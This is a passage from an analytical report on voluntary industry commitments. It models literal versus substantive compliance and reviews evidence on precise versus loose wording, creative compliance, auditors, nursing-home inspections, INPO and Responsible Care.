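The table assumes that money spent on substance is wasted if the law passes anyway. If that money instead counted in full towards complying with the law, the law would cost only another 10 and substance would cost 13 in total, which is still much more than literal compliance.

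#### Adding an audit

Now suppose an auditor sometimes exposes literal compliance as hollow, and that exposure makes the law certain. If the auditor catches half of all cases, the chance of the law under literal compliance is 50% plus 30% of the remaining 50%, or 65%. The total cost rises from 7 to 14. If q is the share of cases the auditor catches, the cost of literal compliance is:

1 + 20 × [q + 0.3 × (1 − q)] = 7 + 14q

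The cost of literal compliance rises to 16, the same as substantive compliance, when q is 9/14. Substantive compliance is therefore cheaper only when the auditor catches more than about 64% of cases.

But the industry can also refuse to sign, or leave the scheme. Once the auditor catches more than about 36% of cases (5/14), literal compliance costs more than making no pledge, so an industry free to choose would make no pledge rather than keep one in spirit.

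Exposure also has to cost the industry enough to make literal compliance more expensive than substantive compliance. If exposure only returned the chance of the law passing to 60%, literal compliance would cost 13 even if an auditor caught every case. Substantive compliance would still cost more, at 16.

#### Adding a stronger threat

A background threat is the prospect that government will legislate if a voluntary scheme fails. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled negotiations between a regulator and polluters under such a threat. In their model, polluters generally agree to larger cuts in pollution when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can produce the best level of pollution control for society, but won't always.

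In the worked example, suppose the chance of a law if there is no pledge rises from 60% to 90%. Refusing to sign then costs the industry 18. If an auditor also catches 80% of hollow compliance, literal compliance costs 18.2 and substance costs 16, so the industry does best by signing and keeping its promise in substance. Without the auditor, literal compliance would still cost only 7, so even with the stronger threat, the industry would sign but not do the work.

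A government could instead promise not to legislate if the industry fulfils the purpose of its pledge. Fulfilling that purpose would then cost 10, which is less than the 12 for making no pledge under the original threat. But the government would still need a way to tell whether the industry had fulfilled it, because if following only the letter of the pledge also ruled out the law, doing so would cost only 1.

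#### Splitting the industry into ten firms

An industry made up of separate firms has a further problem. Suppose the industry in the example consists of ten equal firms. For each firm, acting in substance costs 1, complying only literally costs 0.1, and the law would cost 2. The auditor still catches 80% of hollow compliance. The chance of the law is then 86% if every firm complies only literally and 30% if every firm acts in substance. Suppose also that each firm that switches to substance lowers the chance by a tenth of the difference, or 5.6 percentage points.

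A firm that switches alone spends an extra 0.9 but lowers its own expected cost from the law by only 0.112. If all ten switch, each spends 0.9 and lowers its expected cost by 1.12. Every firm would be better off if they all switched, but each gains most if the others switch and it doesn't. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that, with several firms, free riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

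A larger firm keeps more of the benefit of its own effort. A firm that made up half the industry would spend an extra 4.5 and save 2.8, recovering over 60% of the cost, while each of the ten equal firms would recover about 12%. The larger firm still would not act alone, but a much smaller additional reward might persuade it to.

Penalties on individual firms would also help. If every firm the auditor caught had to pay a penalty of 1, a firm that complied only in letter would pay 0.8 on average. Switching would save it that 0.8 plus the 0.112 on the law, slightly more than the 0.9 it would spend to switch.

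### How the gap can open without bad faith

The worked example assumes that managers compare costs and choose to do little. Without relying on this assumption, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt policies, departments and job titles because society regards them as proper. Having them brings trust and resources, whether or not they improve the work.

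These formal arrangements often fit badly with daily work. A general rule may not suit a particular case, and two respectable policies may conflict. Organisations cope by separating the formal arrangements from what employees do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Such organisations leave the work to professionals and state their goals in terms that are hard to check. For example, hospitals promise to treat patients rather than to cure them, and tend to ignore information on cure rates. Symbolic adoption means adopting the outward form of a standard without changing the work behind it.

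Suppose a chemical company signs an environmental code because every respectable competitor has done so. Head office appoints an environmental manager, who writes a policy and sends it to the plants. A plant manager, whose bonus depends on output, sees that the policy barely covers the plant's equipment and files it away. The environmental manager reports truthfully that every plant has a policy. Nobody has decided to break the promise, and everyone assumes somebody else is carrying it out. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence people show in such arrangements is "in no way fraudulent", and thought it might even encourage them to do their best.

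Their theory covers organisations in general, but they developed it largely with examples such as schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to judge. They expected less decoupling where customers can easily inspect the product, such as a car. A company's toxic releases or its support for researchers are closer to the work of a school, because most people cannot assess them directly.

#### Telling symbolic adoption from deliberate evasion

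Both explanations predict policies without results, so finding such a policy does not show which is right. Nor does resistance to inspection. A company evading its promise wants to avoid being caught, but Meyer and Rowan expected sincere organisations to avoid close inspection too, because it undermines the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith.

Internal records from before the signing would be better evidence. If managers had worked out what it would cost to meet the commitment in spirit and then asked for a discretion clause to avoid that cost, the evasion was deliberate. If they expected the policy to work and never asked how the plants would apply it, symbolic adoption is more likely.

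Researchers could also look at when companies make an effort. If companies are evading deliberately, their effort should rise when a law or an audit becomes more likely and fall when the threat passes. If adoption is symbolic, effort should respond less to such changes, and companies should do little even where evasion saves them nothing. For example, a company that promised to save energy but overlooked cheap repairs that would have cut its bills was probably not evading deliberately.

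A third test is how managers respond when someone privately shows them the gap. Those who believed in the policy should try to close it even if outsiders are unlikely to find out, though they may lack the money or authority to succeed.

Real cases rarely come with all this evidence. The social media companies retreated from the disinformation code just before independent audits began, which would make sense if they had weighed the risk of being caught. But the coming audits may also have led some of them to examine closely, for the first time, what they had promised.

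## Would more precise wording help, or would it only move the evasion?

Vague wording makes a promise easy to keep, so the obvious remedy is to word promises more precisely. Legal scholars discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule sets in advance what people must do, such as driving at no more than 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as driving at "a reasonable speed", leaves a court to decide afterwards whether 60 was reasonable.

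Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write, because the drafters have to settle the details beforehand, while standards usually take more work to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and a court has to do so again afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 100 hours to draft and each company needs one hour to apply it, while a standard takes 10 hours to draft and each company needs four hours to interpret it. For 20 companies, the standard takes less time in total (90 hours against 120), but for 40 companies, the rule does (140 hours against 170).

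Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards when it is easier to find out what the rules require. But a rule can forbid too much or too little. A speed limit of 55 forbids driving at 60 on an empty road but allows 55 in thick fog.

This analysis assumes that a court, or someone like it, will eventually decide what a standard means. Most voluntary commitments have no such arbiter, so a loosely worded pledge may never acquire a definite meaning, which seems to strengthen the case for exact wording. The main objection is based on how companies have responded to exact rules.

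### Designing around an exact rule

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, studied how British companies and their advisers dealt with tax and accounting law. She uses the term "creative compliance" for satisfying the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. Companies that do this redesign a transaction until it fits the words, which is a more active form of literal compliance than picking the easiest reading of a promise, as a chemical company does when it saves office paper.

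British employers had to pay national insurance, a payroll tax, on salaries but not on shares. Some financial firms therefore began paying large bonuses in shares, which staff could sell at once. The government extended the tax to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but did not trade on a recognised exchange.

Companies used the same approach to hide debts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Until 1989, the law counted a business as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could avoid both tests by splitting the shares and the board appointments equally with its bank. It then gave its own directors two votes each and the bank's directors one. The parent controlled every decision, but because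 the business was not legally its subsidiary, the debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

Parliament responded with looser wording. The new law covered any business in which a company had a "participating interest" and which it actually controlled, and legislators refused to define these terms further. Companies then set up joint ventures owned equally by two partners. Each partner claimed it did not control the venture, so the debts appeared in neither partner's accounts.

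Broad principles can also turn back into rules. In a tax case in the early 1980s, British judges judged a scheme by its substance instead of its legal form. They remarked that the transactions in question had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Advisers treated these remarks as a checklist. They gave later schemes a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes, and spread the transactions over a longer period.

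McBarnet concluded that changing the law would not be enough as long as companies and their advisers saw it as material to work on. Her cases show that companies can get around both exact and broad wording. But she chose them as examples of avoidance, so they cannot show which fails more often.

### What auditors saw

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) gives a rough measure, based on a survey of 253 auditors at one large accounting firm. The auditors recalled 515 attempts by clients to manipulate their reported profits and said whether they had made the client correct the accounts.

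The researchers counted an accounting requirement as precise if it contained a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or banned the treatment. They called an attempt "structured" if the client had changed the timing or nature of a real transaction, and "unstructured" if the client had only made a convenient estimate or judgement.

Lease accounting shows how structuring works. An American requirement made companies record a leased asset on their balance sheets if the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's expected life. For a machine expected to last 20 years, the threshold was 15 years. A company that wanted to keep the machine off its balance sheet could sign a 14-year lease, as long as the lease met none of the other tests for recording it. If the requirement had covered leases lasting "most" of the machine's life, the company could not have been sure that 14 years was short enough.

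*Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002), a review of accounting research, gives the survey's results in detail.

| Accounting requirement | Unstructured attempts corrected | Structured attempts corrected | All attempts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 39% of 292 | 33% of 21 | 39% of 313 |
| Precise | 62% of 156 | 15% of 46 | 51% of 202 |

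Precise wording prevented some of the evasion and seemed to help overall, since auditors stopped a larger share of attempts when the requirement was precise. But it also moved some of the evasion into structuring. Clients had structured 23% of the attempts under precise requirements, compared with 7% under imprecise ones. Among the attempts that auditors let through, the structured share was 40% under precise requirements and 7% under imprecise ones.

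The auditors' explanations cast doubt on this benefit. When they stopped an unstructured attempt under a precise requirement, they often said that the client had not known about the requirement, which is unlikely for a pledge that the company helped to write. When a client had clearly met the exact criteria, auditors were usually reluctant to object that the transaction's substance was different, even if the text warned that the criteria did not apply in every case.

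The survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it misses schemes that fooled them and any managers whom an exact requirement discouraged from trying. Subjects with precise requirements, such as leases, also differ in other ways from subjects without them, such as estimating the likely cost of a lawsuit.

### Experiments on exact and loose wording

Experiments can vary the wording alone, but their results conflict. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. When the requirement was less precise, the executives were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that favoured the result management wanted. They also agreed with each other more, although exact wording is supposed to produce agreement.

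Experiments with auditors, however, tend to suggest that more precise wording helps. Nelson's review describes one by Trompeter (1994), who gave audit partners three cases in which a client wanted to report a higher income. In one case, the accounting requirement clearly ruled out the client's method. In the other two, the method was wrong but arguable. The partners were more likely to give way to the client in the arguable cases.

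Both results make sense if loose wording weakens whichever side has to prove its case. An auditor who wants to overrule a client needs something definite to point to, and so does an executive who wants to report aggressively, in case a regulator or court later challenges the accounts. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly.

Nelson points out that most of the experiments in which loose wording led to worse reporting gave people a reason to report aggressively. In another experiment, auditors judging whether a loss could be "reasonably estimated" interpreted the phrase more cautiously when the client exposed them to a greater risk of lawsuits. Loose wording leaves people freer to follow their incentives, which can favour caution. Nelson therefore recommends combining imprecise requirements with vigorous enforcement.

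Exact wording doesn't remove this freedom, because somebody still has to judge the facts. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), in *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting*, tested tax practitioners with a vague verbal threshold and with a stricter numerical one. Suppose an adviser who wants to please a client may support a deduction only if it has a "reasonable" chance of surviving a challenge. The adviser can stretch the word "reasonable". If the threshold is 40% instead, the adviser can put the chance at 45%. In the study, practitioners interpreted the words generously under the verbal threshold and the evidence generously under the numerical one, and their decisions were equally aggressive.

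Social media companies had similar freedom when they counted fake accounts under the 2022 disinformation code.

### Thirty-one standards and a thousand regulations

Even inspectors with no stake in the result can apply exact rules inconsistently. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards, such as one requiring homes to respect residents' dignity. Most American inspectors checked more than a thousand federal and state regulations. The researchers expected the Australian standards to produce inconsistent ratings and were embarrassed to describe them to American regulators.

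In a test of the standards, an experienced nurse visited 50 Australian nursing homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. They separately rated each standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Their total scores for each home had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. They gave the same rating 88% of the time on whether a home had a "homelike environment", which sounds subjective.

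American inspectors agreed much less. In 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal teams recorded 437 violations between them but agreed on only 8%. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first team had cited.

These figures exaggerate the difference because the Australian percentages count every rating, including the standards that a home met, while the American ones count only violations. If two inspectors checked 100 items and each found ten faults, five of them the same, they would agree on 90 of the items but on only five of the 15 faults that either of them found. The counting method probably does not explain the whole gap, because the Australian raters agreed about as often on failures as on passes.

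The timing of the inspections also matters. The Wisconsin inspections were about a month apart and the Tennessee ones a day apart, while the Australian nurse worked alongside the inspectors. When two American teams visited 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts at the same time, both teams cited 58% of the violations. That is much closer to the Australian results but still suggests less agreement.

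Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not keep a thousand regulations in mind, so they formed a general impression of what was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. The same problem might lead to one citation, three or none, depending on how hard they searched and how serious they thought the home's problems were overall. Legislators had added detail to limit inspectors' discretion, but the long list gave inspectors more choice.

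In one case, a team marked every dietary regulation as met because the home's food problems looked too serious to check in the time available. A dietician who visited two weeks later found that the home had broken many of them.

Australian inspectors had few enough standards to discuss them one by one, and they had to explain every rating to the home's managers. If they lacked the evidence for a rating, they had to go back and collect it.

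The two systems differed in how many requirements they had and in how exact those requirements were. Kaplow warned against confusing these differences, since a rule can be simple and a standard complicated. The American inspectors' difficulties came largely from the number of requirements. The comparison is therefore good evidence against adding hundreds of detailed requirements to a pledge, but poor evidence against making its one vague target exact.

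Agreement among inspectors doesn't guarantee good care either, because consistent ratings only help residents if somebody acts on them. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reported that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa, the country's largest operator, had failed health and safety standards. That report came more than two decades after the study, so it does not test the original standards.

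### Who decides what the words mean

Who interprets the wording helps explain much of the conflicting evidence. The Australian standards were broad, but inspectors rather than the homes themselves decided whether the standards had been met, and the two sides largely agreed on what the words meant. About 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. When 410 directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warned that without a community that shared an understanding of the words, broad standards would lead to "unchecked domination" by whoever had the power to interpret them.

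In a voluntary commitment, the company usually decides what the wording means, as it did under Responsible Care. The programme's codes were worded no more loosely than Australia's requirement that nursing homes provide a homelike environment, but no outsider had the authority to challenge a member's interpretation.

In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) tested the interpreter's role directly. They gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet and asked how they would report it. Some worked under a broad principle and others under exact rules. Jamal and Tan also varied whether the auditor cared most about principles, rules or pleasing the client.

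Under the broad principle, managers were least likely to hide the lease when the auditor cared about principles, but under exact rules the type of auditor made no difference to them. Jamal and Tan concluded that looser requirements would improve reporting only if auditors also changed how they thought. Boyle similarly found, in an experiment with 191 managers, that under more exact rules they disregarded whether the auditor justified a correction by professional judgement or by industry norms.

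Outside interpretation cannot be the whole explanation, because two experiments conflict on when outsiders matter. Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made executives less aggressive under the precise requirement but had no effect under the imprecise one, while Jamal and Tan found that the auditor mattered only under the imprecise one. A strong committee may be better at enforcing any requirement, while an auditor who cares about principles interprets a broad one differently. The executives under the imprecise requirement were also already more cautious, so the committee may have had less to prevent.

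An outside interpreter also has to be willing to act. In 1991 Britain set up the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which could challenge accounts that followed the rules but did not give "a true and fair view" of the company. By 2001, according to McBarnet, the panel had never used that principle against creative compliance. It had used a related requirement, that companies report the substance of their transactions, only once, against a small company. British regulators feared that losing in court would permanently weaken a principle, and one of them said that "a daft judge can kill a standard". The panel's members also worried that the power was too blunt.

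Leaving such a power untested may help regulators, since companies cannot be sure how far it reaches. McBarnet thought this uncertainty might make companies more careful, but that the effect would fade if nobody ever used the power.

Exact wording reduces the need for someone to interpret a commitment but does not remove it. A company can still choose convenient evidence, or meet an exact target that measures the wrong thing, as the Project Merlin banks did with gross lending. It can also switch to something the text does not cover, as DuPont did when it replaced PFOA with a related chemical. Someone with authority to apply the commitment's purpose could object in all these cases, while an auditor with authority only to check the wording could object to false evidence but not to the rest.

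### How far the findings apply to company pledges

Many of the people in these experiments were experienced executives, auditors and tax advisers, so their decisions are more informative than students' would be. But each considered a hypothetical case and had little to lose. Nelson advises using experiments to learn which way people respond, without expecting effects of the same size in practice.

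A bigger difference between accounting and voluntary commitments is that the law requires companies to publish accounts, auditors check them, and shareholders or regulators can go to court. If chief financial officers are more careful under loose wording because they fear a later challenge, the effect should weaken or disappear when a company judges its own pledge. The finding that loose wording can make people more careful is therefore the least likely to apply to voluntary commitments.

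The finding that people aim for exact thresholds is more likely to apply to voluntary pledges, because it requires only that a company knows the threshold and has an incentive to aim for it. A company that writes its own pledge knows the threshold and can also choose one it will reach anyway, which accountants cannot do with a legal requirement.

Companies can also drop a voluntary pledge they dislike, whereas a manager who dislikes an accounting rule has to spend money restructuring a transaction to get around it. Researchers who study accounting may therefore find more creative compliance, and fewer open withdrawals, than they would if they studied voluntary commitments.

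Finally, the experiments tested individuals, whereas a company's pledge depends on many people. A head office may interpret it generously, but a plant manager may never read it. Although none of these experiments tested this, exact wording might help more in a company than in an experiment, because an instruction to cut releases by 30% is easier to pass on than one to act responsibly.

### The case for leaving some promises loose

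Some subjects are hard to put into exact terms. Nelson notes that drafters can set a threshold for a lease because it involves a physical asset and a fixed series of payments. The cost of a lawsuit, however, depends on estimates that nobody can make reliably beforehand, and so does a pledge about a risk that scientists do not yet understand. If signatories pick a number too early, companies may spend their money reaching it while a more serious problem goes unmeasured.

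Loose wording can also make agreement possible. Governments, the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups negotiated and accepted Australia's 31 nursing-home standards, which were so broad that critics called them "motherhood statements". More exact terms might have driven some of these groups away. The problem is worse for voluntary industry commitments, because any company can refuse to sign, and the companies that most need to change would often find exact terms the most expensive.

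A broad commitment can become more exact as people gain experience with it. Accounting requirements gradually accumulate examples and official guidance, and Nelson suggests that newer systems look more principle-based partly because they have had less time to accumulate them. The British requirement to report the substance of transactions took nine years to complete, and it gained detailed examples because companies demanded guidance. McBarnet saw these additions as new material for creative compliance, but honest companies could also use them to work out what to do.

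American nursing-home regulations show how this process can go too far. Homes complained that inspectors applied broad standards inconsistently, and consumer groups complained that nobody could enforce them. Both asked for more exact wording, as did legislators, scientists and lawyers. Regulators split one standard into two, then each of those into three, and by 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards.

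These arguments justify loose wording while people are still learning, but not indefinitely. They also depend on somebody comparing how signatories interpret the words. The European Commission did this with the 2018 disinformation code before pressing for the more exact 2022 version. Under Responsible Care, outsiders could rarely see how individual members interpreted the codes, so they could seldom learn which parts needed tightening.

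## When have voluntary commitments changed behaviour?

Australia's nursing-home standards were broadly worded, but government inspectors decided whether homes met them. A few voluntary schemes have achieved similar discipline. The best-documented is in American nuclear power, where the operators' own inspectors pursue an aim as broad as "excellence".

### How often voluntary schemes succeed

Such successes are uncommon. *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a review by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, assessed 161 voluntary schemes, over three quarters of them from the European Union, the United States or Canada. It scored each scheme as low, medium or high on the share of its targets that companies met, the share of relevant companies that joined, and how ambitious the targets were. A share of 50% or less counted as low. Ambition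 counted as low if the targets required nothing beyond business as usual or fell short of the policy goal.

A voluntary scheme needs ambitious targets, wide participation and high compliance. The RSPB gives the example of an industry of identical firms, half of which promise to cut their emissions by 20%. If four fifths of those firms keep the promise and no other firm cuts its emissions, the industry's emissions fall by only 8%.

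Among the schemes with enough information to judge, 64% scored low on meeting their targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation. Overall, 82% scored low on at least one measure. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could score only 16% of the schemes on all three.

The RSPB campaigns for environmental laws, and its review criticised the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. Its researchers found schemes through web searches and did not formally check the quality of their sources. Some of those sources were the industries' own reports, which would tend to overstate the schemes' success and so probably counteracted any bias the charity had against them.

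Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The OECD's *Voluntary approaches for environmental policy* (2003), which drew on new case studies and earlier research, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency generally low. Schemes were likely to achieve little if too few resources went into preparing, negotiating and enforcing them. The RSPB also cites a 2008 analysis by Darnall and Sides, which combined nine studies of American schemes and found that participants did not improve significantly more than non-participants.

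Voluntary schemes seem more likely to succeed under government pressure. Of the schemes that ran alongside other policies, such as taxes or regulations, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% had no low scores on the measures the RSPB could assess, compared with 8% of all other schemes. However, the other schemes included some for which the researchers had no information about threats or other policies. The RSPB also gave a scheme credit for reaching a target whatever the cause, so an accompanying tax or law may have been responsible for much of the success.

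### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote safety at its plants, and a few years later INPO began inspecting them. INPO supplements the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut. After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

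At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing their report. They watched staff respond to simulated events and examined how well the plant corrected its own mistakes. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its reports did not follow a checklist.

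INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at that meeting. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the sites with the top grade.

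The other chief executives understood the business, so they were unlikely to accept a weak excuse. They also had a reason to help, and might offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. One of them said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

A plant's grade also affected its insurance premiums. The companies insured their plants against damage and interruptions through an industry mutual, which could look at INPO's grades and charged top-rated sites less. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and would have risked losing its cover.

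INPO kept its grades confidential but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, so a company that ignored INPO's inspectors risked having to deal with the government. From December 1984 the inspectors reported widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters detailing its concerns. Those concerns eventually prompted the NRC to shut the plant. A panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

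That happened in 1988, more than three years after the first reports. The National Commission treats Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's authority, but the case also shows that pressure from other companies was not enough until the regulator acted.

Nuclear plants became safer over the following decades. Emergency automatic shutdowns became much rarer, and according to the National Commission, the industry's collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission credits INPO with part of the improvement. It is hard to say how large a part, because INPO inspected every plant, leaving no outside group for comparison, and the NRC and the insurers were inspecting the same plants.

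INPO's inspections did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting American plants for about two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. The government regulator, the NRC, did not prevent the damage either. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, NRC inspectors had worried about corrosion the previous autumn and prepared an emergency order to shut the plant, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances.

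INPO has lasted, however, and helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States submits under that treaty.

### Why few industries can copy INPO

Nuclear companies stand to lose heavily from each other's accidents. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the industry's leaders as feeling like "hostages of each other", the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on how the industry changed. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, writes that American law in effect makes reactor owners insure one another. Chemical companies also suffer from each other's accidents, but gradual pollution at one plant rarely threatens the rest of the industry.

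The nuclear companies were also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and similar enough for one company's staff to judge another's plant. They could afford thorough inspections. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor. It matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

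The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not lobby for the nuclear industry. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists its exclusive focus on nuclear safety among the reasons it works. But the American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote safety standards for the oil industry and also lobbied for it. Industry officials told the National Commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) reported that, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, API began planning a safety programme with independent audits that would draw on practices in the nuclear and chemical industries.

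### Responsible Care after outside audits

The American chemical association added outside checks to Responsible Care years after starting it, so the programme could in principle show whether such checks can improve a weak scheme. Basta (2004) reported in *Caring about responsible care* that a new version, due to start in 2005, would require third-party audits of members' management systems. Andrew King says the association made the change in response to his earlier research with Lenox. The association also set up a system for disciplining and helping companies that did not comply.

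King thought these changes had helped. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, he cited a 2005 paper he had written with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that members were now more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. But the paper came out the year the new version of the programme took effect, so it can hardly have measured the effect of the audits. King also had a personal reason to welcome signs that his advice had worked.

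The studies that compared members' pollution and accidents with those of similar companies used data from 2001 or earlier, so they don't settle the question either. Basta wrote that toxic emissions were falling and workplaces were becoming safer, but gave no figures and no comparison with companies outside the programme.

The National Commission repeats a claim that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme succeeded more through pressure from executives at leading firms than through its power to expel members. On pollution, at least, researchers have found little evidence that it succeeded. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* quotes King's worry that such schemes "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators".

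### What each ingredient contributes

INPO combined outside inspection, comparison between companies, financial penalties, a direct benefit to members and a regulator that could step in, so its record alone cannot show which mattered most. Other cases help to separate their effects.

#### Outside verification

Even independent monitoring achieves little if the commitment is too narrow. The International Food and Beverage Alliance, a group of large companies, pledged to market food and drink to children responsibly. According to the RSPB, monitors commissioned by the alliance found that members complied with more than 90% of their commitments, yet children's exposure to marketing for unhealthy products fell only slightly.

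The food companies' pledges typically covered only programmes where children under 12 made up at least 35–50% of the audience. A programme with a million viewers, 300,000 of them under 12, would not have been covered. Many smaller food companies had not signed. The monitors could confirm that members had kept these promises, whereas INPO's inspectors could criticise anything that made a nuclear plant less safe.

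#### Comparison between companies

Platforms became slower to review reports under the European hate speech code despite regular published comparisons. INPO's comparison seems to have had more effect, although the public never saw the grades. Who sees a comparison may therefore matter more than how many people see it. Chief executives cared what their peers thought, and those peers could judge their explanations.

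Confidentiality may also encourage plants to admit problems, but it prevents the public from checking whether INPO is strict. Chemical executives discussed their results with one another too, but their companies had assessed themselves, whereas nuclear executives had to answer for grades that INPO had given their plants.

#### Sanctions

Denmark attached a clear penalty to its energy agreements, which began in 1996 alongside a set of green taxes. Energy-intensive firms that signed an agreement with the government received a rebate of almost the whole tax. In return, they had to complete a verified energy audit and, within three years, make every improvement that met a set standard for paying back its cost. A firm that failed to do so had to repay the whole rebate.

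Resources reports that the agreements reduced emissions or energy use by 2–8%, though the higher estimate comes from a study of only a few firms. Across the energy programmes it compared, strong incentives brought in many more participants but had a limited effect on how much each participant did. The Danish result is modest for such a strong penalty, perhaps because firms had to make only those improvements that would pay for themselves.

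The rebate also removed most of the tax, and the full tax might have encouraged larger savings. The OECD concluded that a voluntary scheme can weaken a tax or tradable permit system when added to it.

#### Background threat

The RSPB's comparison is the broadest evidence that government pressure helps, and Peach Bottom is an example of how it can work. The National Commission also describes two cases where the government stepped back.

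In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns failed to prepare for a sharp fall in the housing market. The EPA also held off regulating coal ash while electricity companies followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The National Commission chose these cases as warnings, and neither proves that a regulator would have prevented the failure.

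From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked in offshore drilling were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Britain had long required operators to make a "safety case", which sets out a rig's hazards and how the operator will control them. The American Petroleum Institute had resisted a requirement for safety management systems and favoured voluntary practices. Differences in drilling conditions may explain part of the gap, but companies' attitudes to safety are unlikely to explain the rest, since many of the same companies operated in both places.

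#### Private benefit

Companies need less policing when keeping a promise also makes them money. At Port Lincoln in Australia, fishermen agreed to lower catch limits for bluefin tuna and lobster. The Tuck School of Business reports that their profits rose and their costs fell. The lobsters they left in the sea produced more eggs, which made lobsters easier to catch later.

Aircraft manufacturers also had a strong commercial reason to improve safety, since only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s. The National Commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much. Federal regulation and better technology must account for part of the fall.

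Private and public interests rarely match so closely. Gunningham thought the chemical industry might be one of the few cases where they were close enough for self-regulation to work. But he warned that shareholders' demand for short-term profit and the different interests of smaller firms could undermine Responsible Care.

Insurance can give companies a private benefit, as lower premiums did for nuclear plants. It can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions more than make up for this carelessness. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers, and when a specialised insurer covers the risk, ideally one that the insured companies own together.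 Nuclear power comes close to meeting these conditions.

Insurers elsewhere have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

### When companies pay their own auditors

Outside verification is weaker when the company being checked chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor earns £100,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for ten years. A critical report that loses the client would cost the auditor £1 million. If a lenient report had a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed £20 million for leniency to cost the auditor more on average.

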